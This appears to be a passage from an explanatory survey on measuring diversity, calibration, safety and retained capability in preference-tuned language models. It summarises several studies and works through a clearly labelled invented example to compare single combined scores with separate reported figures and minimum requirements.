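Here $p$ is the user's patience, the probability that they ask for another response after each one. The term $n_i$ is 1 if response $i$ is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one, and a reward model scores the response's quality, $u_i$, from 1 to 10. The fraction in front keeps the maximum at 10.

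Suppose one model always tells the same story, with a quality of 7, and another tells ten different stories, each with a quality of 5. At the benchmark's patience setting of 0.8, the first model scores 1.6 and the second scores 5. At a patience of zero, only the first response counts, so the models score 7 and 5. The order changes at a patience of about 0.29, so which model ranks higher depends on how patient users are assumed to be.

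The table gives results for some of the 20 models they tested, all released by early 2025.

| Model | Distinct responses out of ten | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.04 | 2.67 |

Llama 3.2 1B gave the most distinct responses, but its utility was lower than GPT-4o's because its responses were worse. Larger open models did better than smaller ones when only the first response counted, but they lost more utility as patience rose.

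Small differences in these counts mean little, because the classifier makes mistakes. It agreed with human labels on 79% of 100 test pairs according to the main text, and on 71% according to the appendix. If it wrongly separated equivalent responses 20% of the time, and its errors were independent, ten equivalent responses would count as about two distinct ones on average, close to the score of Claude 3 Opus.

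Zhang and colleagues leave open how much variety users want. A user who asks for a dice roll needs varied results, but one who asks which car to buy may reasonably expect the same advice every time.

### Do the properties move together?

Utility gives repeated responses zero, so it can rise just because a model repeats itself less. When utility is the measure of quality, quality and variety can therefore appear to rise together. *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025) trained models with a score for value and originality and reported gains in both quality and novelty on NoveltyBench, but it used utility to measure quality. A KL penalty made both gains smaller.

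The fiction experiment by Wang and colleagues is better evidence that quality and diversity can improve together, because it scored the quality of each story separately. With sets of five stories, average quality was 10.6 out of 14 for ordinary DPO and 11.5 for their version, which also spread the stories more evenly across genres. The training data favoured this result, since the chosen sets came from a stronger model that had been asked for five different genres.

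#### Five properties of one base model

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) compares several tuning methods on factuality, safety, conciseness, proactivity (offering a constructive alternative when refusing a harmful request) and diversity. The researchers trained LLaMA 7B, a 2023 model, with SFT, then applied PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO using a mix of general and safety data. Llama 3.1 70B compared most responses with reference answers. Its verdicts agreed with human verdicts 98% of the time on safety and 85% on proactivity.

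No method was best at everything. DPO and KTO did best on factuality with unfamiliar prompts, while DPO and PPO did best on safety. On one set of harmful requests outside the training data, the SFT model gave unsafe answers 58% of the time, compared with 11% for DPO, 18% for PPO and 42% for ORPO. DPO's long responses helped it offer alternatives when refusing but made it less concise on ordinary prompts. PPO balanced these two properties best.

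Janiak and colleagues measured diversity on 16 responses per prompt. The average of three metrics looked similar across methods, but embedding distance was lower than under SFT for every method except ORPO. A report that averages several metrics can therefore hide a loss in one of them.

#### Variety and retained capability in twelve models

In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models to draw random numbers from mathematical distributions. They use "calibration" to mean that a model's outputs follow the requested distribution. They did not test whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy.

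They then tested whether the training had affected performance on other tasks. They drew 100 answers to each of 102 open-ended prompts, such as a request to name a city, and calculated the share that were unique. They also measured NoveltyBench utility, and tested general ability with five tests of 100 items each. The table shows results for four models before and after one version of the training.

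| Model | Unique answers | NoveltyBench utility | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 10.9% → 49.1% | 3.39 → 4.10 | 68.2 → 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.8% → 40.1% | 2.27 → 2.86 | 71.6 → 67.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 36.2% → 73.0% | 3.79 → 2.18 | 46.3 → 33.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.4% → 18.8% | 3.39 → 3.13 | 48.0 → 46.3 |

Unique answers and utility both rose in eight of the 12 models and both fell in three. The remaining model, GPT-OSS, gave twice as many unique answers but had much lower utility. General ability fell in nine models, including five of the eight that improved on both measures. Some of these changes could be due to chance because there were so few test items, but Baldelli and colleagues found a substantial loss on GSM8K. They suggest that training on short answers without reasoning may have caused it.

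#### Variety and confidence

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety and the loss of calibration to the KL penalty, which gives a theoretical reason to expect the two to decline together. They report that their separate entropy weight improved both variety and calibration on multiple-choice questions. However, their proof concerns agreement with raters' preferences. If 60% of raters prefer an answer, a model that gives it 60% of the time matches the raters, but the answer may still be wrong.

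*Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) found that ECE rose as preference tuning continued in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and that a stronger penalty limited the rise. It also gives the average of $2\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ over prompts as an upper bound on the change in ECE. If the divergence is the same on every prompt, the bound reaches 1 at a divergence of 0.125. Beyond that point the bound is uninformative, because ECE cannot exceed 1.

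These results don't support a general rule that the properties rise and fall together. The link between variety and calibration has a plausible mechanism, but the evidence for it comes mainly from one 7-billion-parameter model. Variety and general ability moved in the same direction in some models and in opposite directions in others. Slocum and colleagues come closest to a full comparison, reporting win rate, variety and calibration for the same models. However, their mathematics results compare two tuned versions, so they don't show how tuning changed mathematical ability relative to the untuned model.

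### A worked report

Alder, Birch and all their figures are invented. Their developer trained both models with DPO from the same SFT model, but on different preference pairs. Brackets show 95% intervals, except in the two ability rows, where they show 90% intervals for equivalence tests with a 3-point margin.

| | Base | SFT | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the SFT model | – | – | 62% (59 to 65) | 57% (54 to 60) |
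| Effective number of stories | 9.2 | 5.6 | 1.8 (1.7 to 1.9) | 5.1 (4.9 to 5.3) |
| ECE | 3% | 5% | 16% (14 to 18) | 6% (4 to 8) |
| Mathematics, change from SFT | – | – | −0.8 (−2.2 to +0.6), retained | −4.1 (−5.8 to −2.4), not retained |
| Translation, change from SFT | – | – | −2.0 (−6.0 to +2.0), undecided | −0.5 (−4.5 to +3.5), undecided |

The intervals for the two win rates overlap slightly, but both models answered the same 805 prompts, so a paired analysis is possible. If the judge gave both models the same verdict on 70% of the prompts, this analysis puts Alder's lead between 1.2 and 8.8 points, and chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

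Birch got worse at mathematics, because its whole interval is below zero. The translation test had only 200 items, too few to show whether either model kept that ability.

#### Choosing for a use

Someone who wants a single answer to general questions should choose Alder for its higher win rate. A mathematics tutoring service should also choose Alder, because it kept its mathematical ability. An advertising agency that asks for ten ideas at a time should choose Birch, because Alder would offer fewer than two distinct ideas.

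Birch also looks better for a helpline that passes low-confidence answers to a person. But the helpline relies on confidence to find errors, so its operators should also ask for each model's AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If Alder's is high, temperature scaling might correct its overconfidence well enough to make it the better choice.

#### How much data each figure needs

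| Figure | Checkpoints | Items | Samples per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | DPO, with SFT as the opponent | 805 prompts | 1 from each model |
| Effective number of outputs | Base, SFT, DPO | 200 prompts | 16 |
| ECE | Base, SFT, DPO | 2,000 questions with known answers | None for token probabilities, 1 for stated confidence |
| Capability change | SFT, DPO | About 1,100 per ability | 1 |

The figure of 1,100 assumes that tuning changes the result on 12% of items and that gains and losses cancel out. An equivalence test with a margin of 3 points would then pass the model 80% of the time. A margin of 1 point would require about nine times as many items.

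The developer should draw the same number of samples from every model when measuring variety. A model that writes ten different stories equally often will produce about eight of them in 16 samples but only six or seven in ten samples, so drawing fewer samples makes it look less varied.

Leaving out the base model would make Birch look better than it is. Birch kept 91% of the SFT model's effective number of stories but only 55% of the base model's, because SFT had already removed much of the variety. However, the base model is a poor opponent for measuring win rates. In the Olmo 3 study by Karouzos and colleagues, both finished models beat it on nearly every story prompt, so their win rates against it could hardly distinguish them.

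Testing a model with one attempt per problem measures how reliably it uses an ability. On GSM8K, the base model in that study solved 56% of the problems on the first attempt, but with 16 attempts per problem it solved at least 94% of them at least once, about as many as the tuned models did. A developer who wants to know whether an ability has disappeared or only become less reliable should therefore allow several attempts.

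### One score, several columns or minimum requirements

A combined score gives developers one target and buyers a simple ranking. Its weights also make explicit how much variety or calibration counts, which people otherwise decide informally. NoveltyBench's utility score works this way, and a patience parameter sets the value of further responses.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a related proposal by Kalai and colleagues to penalize confident errors more than "I don't know". Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and "I don't know" scores zero. Answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%, so a model that misjudges its own accuracy loses points.

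A combined score is weak because no single set of weights suits every use. Suppose a score added a fixed number of points to the win rate for each effective output. Alder would rank first if each effective output were worth 1 point, and Birch would rank first if each were worth 2. A high win rate could also offset a serious loss in another property.

Separate columns avoid both problems. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want researchers to report a calibration score with every main metric, including win rates. They also want leaderboards to add a calibration column and reviewers to treat a missing score as a flaw in the method. For win rates, the calibration score will usually have to come from different prompts, because open-ended requests, such as one for a story, have no correct answer to check against.

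Reporting more properties beside the win rate gives developers more chances to advertise whichever result looks best. If two models are identical and a developer tests four independent properties at the 5% level, the chance of finding at least one false difference is about 19%. Developers can reduce this problem by choosing the properties and the main comparison before seeing the results. Reporting more properties also doesn't produce a ranking when each model is better at something, as with Alder and Birch.

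A developer who has to choose one model can set minimum requirements and pick the model with the highest win rate among those that meet them. The developer then doesn't have to decide how many points of win rate an extra story is worth. OpenAI's promise to block launches over behavioural problems follows the same principle.

Suppose the developer requires at least four effective stories, an ECE of no more than 10% and no loss of mathematics beyond the margin. Alder fails the first two requirements and Birch fails the third, so the developer should release neither. Separate requirements show what further training has to fix, whereas a combined score would only have ranked one model above the other. The developer could add mathematics to Birch's training data, or merge Birch with the SFT model, and test the result.

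Any pass/fail limit on these properties is partly arbitrary. If the limit on expected calibration error (ECE) is 10%, a model at 9.9% passes and one at 10.1% fails, although the difference is well within the measurement error. Developers also have no incentive to improve a property once it passes. Requiring the whole confidence interval to meet the limit makes a lucky pass less likely, but it rejects some good models when the test is small. The right limits depend on the use, so developers should publish the separate figures with their intervals and let users set their own requirements.
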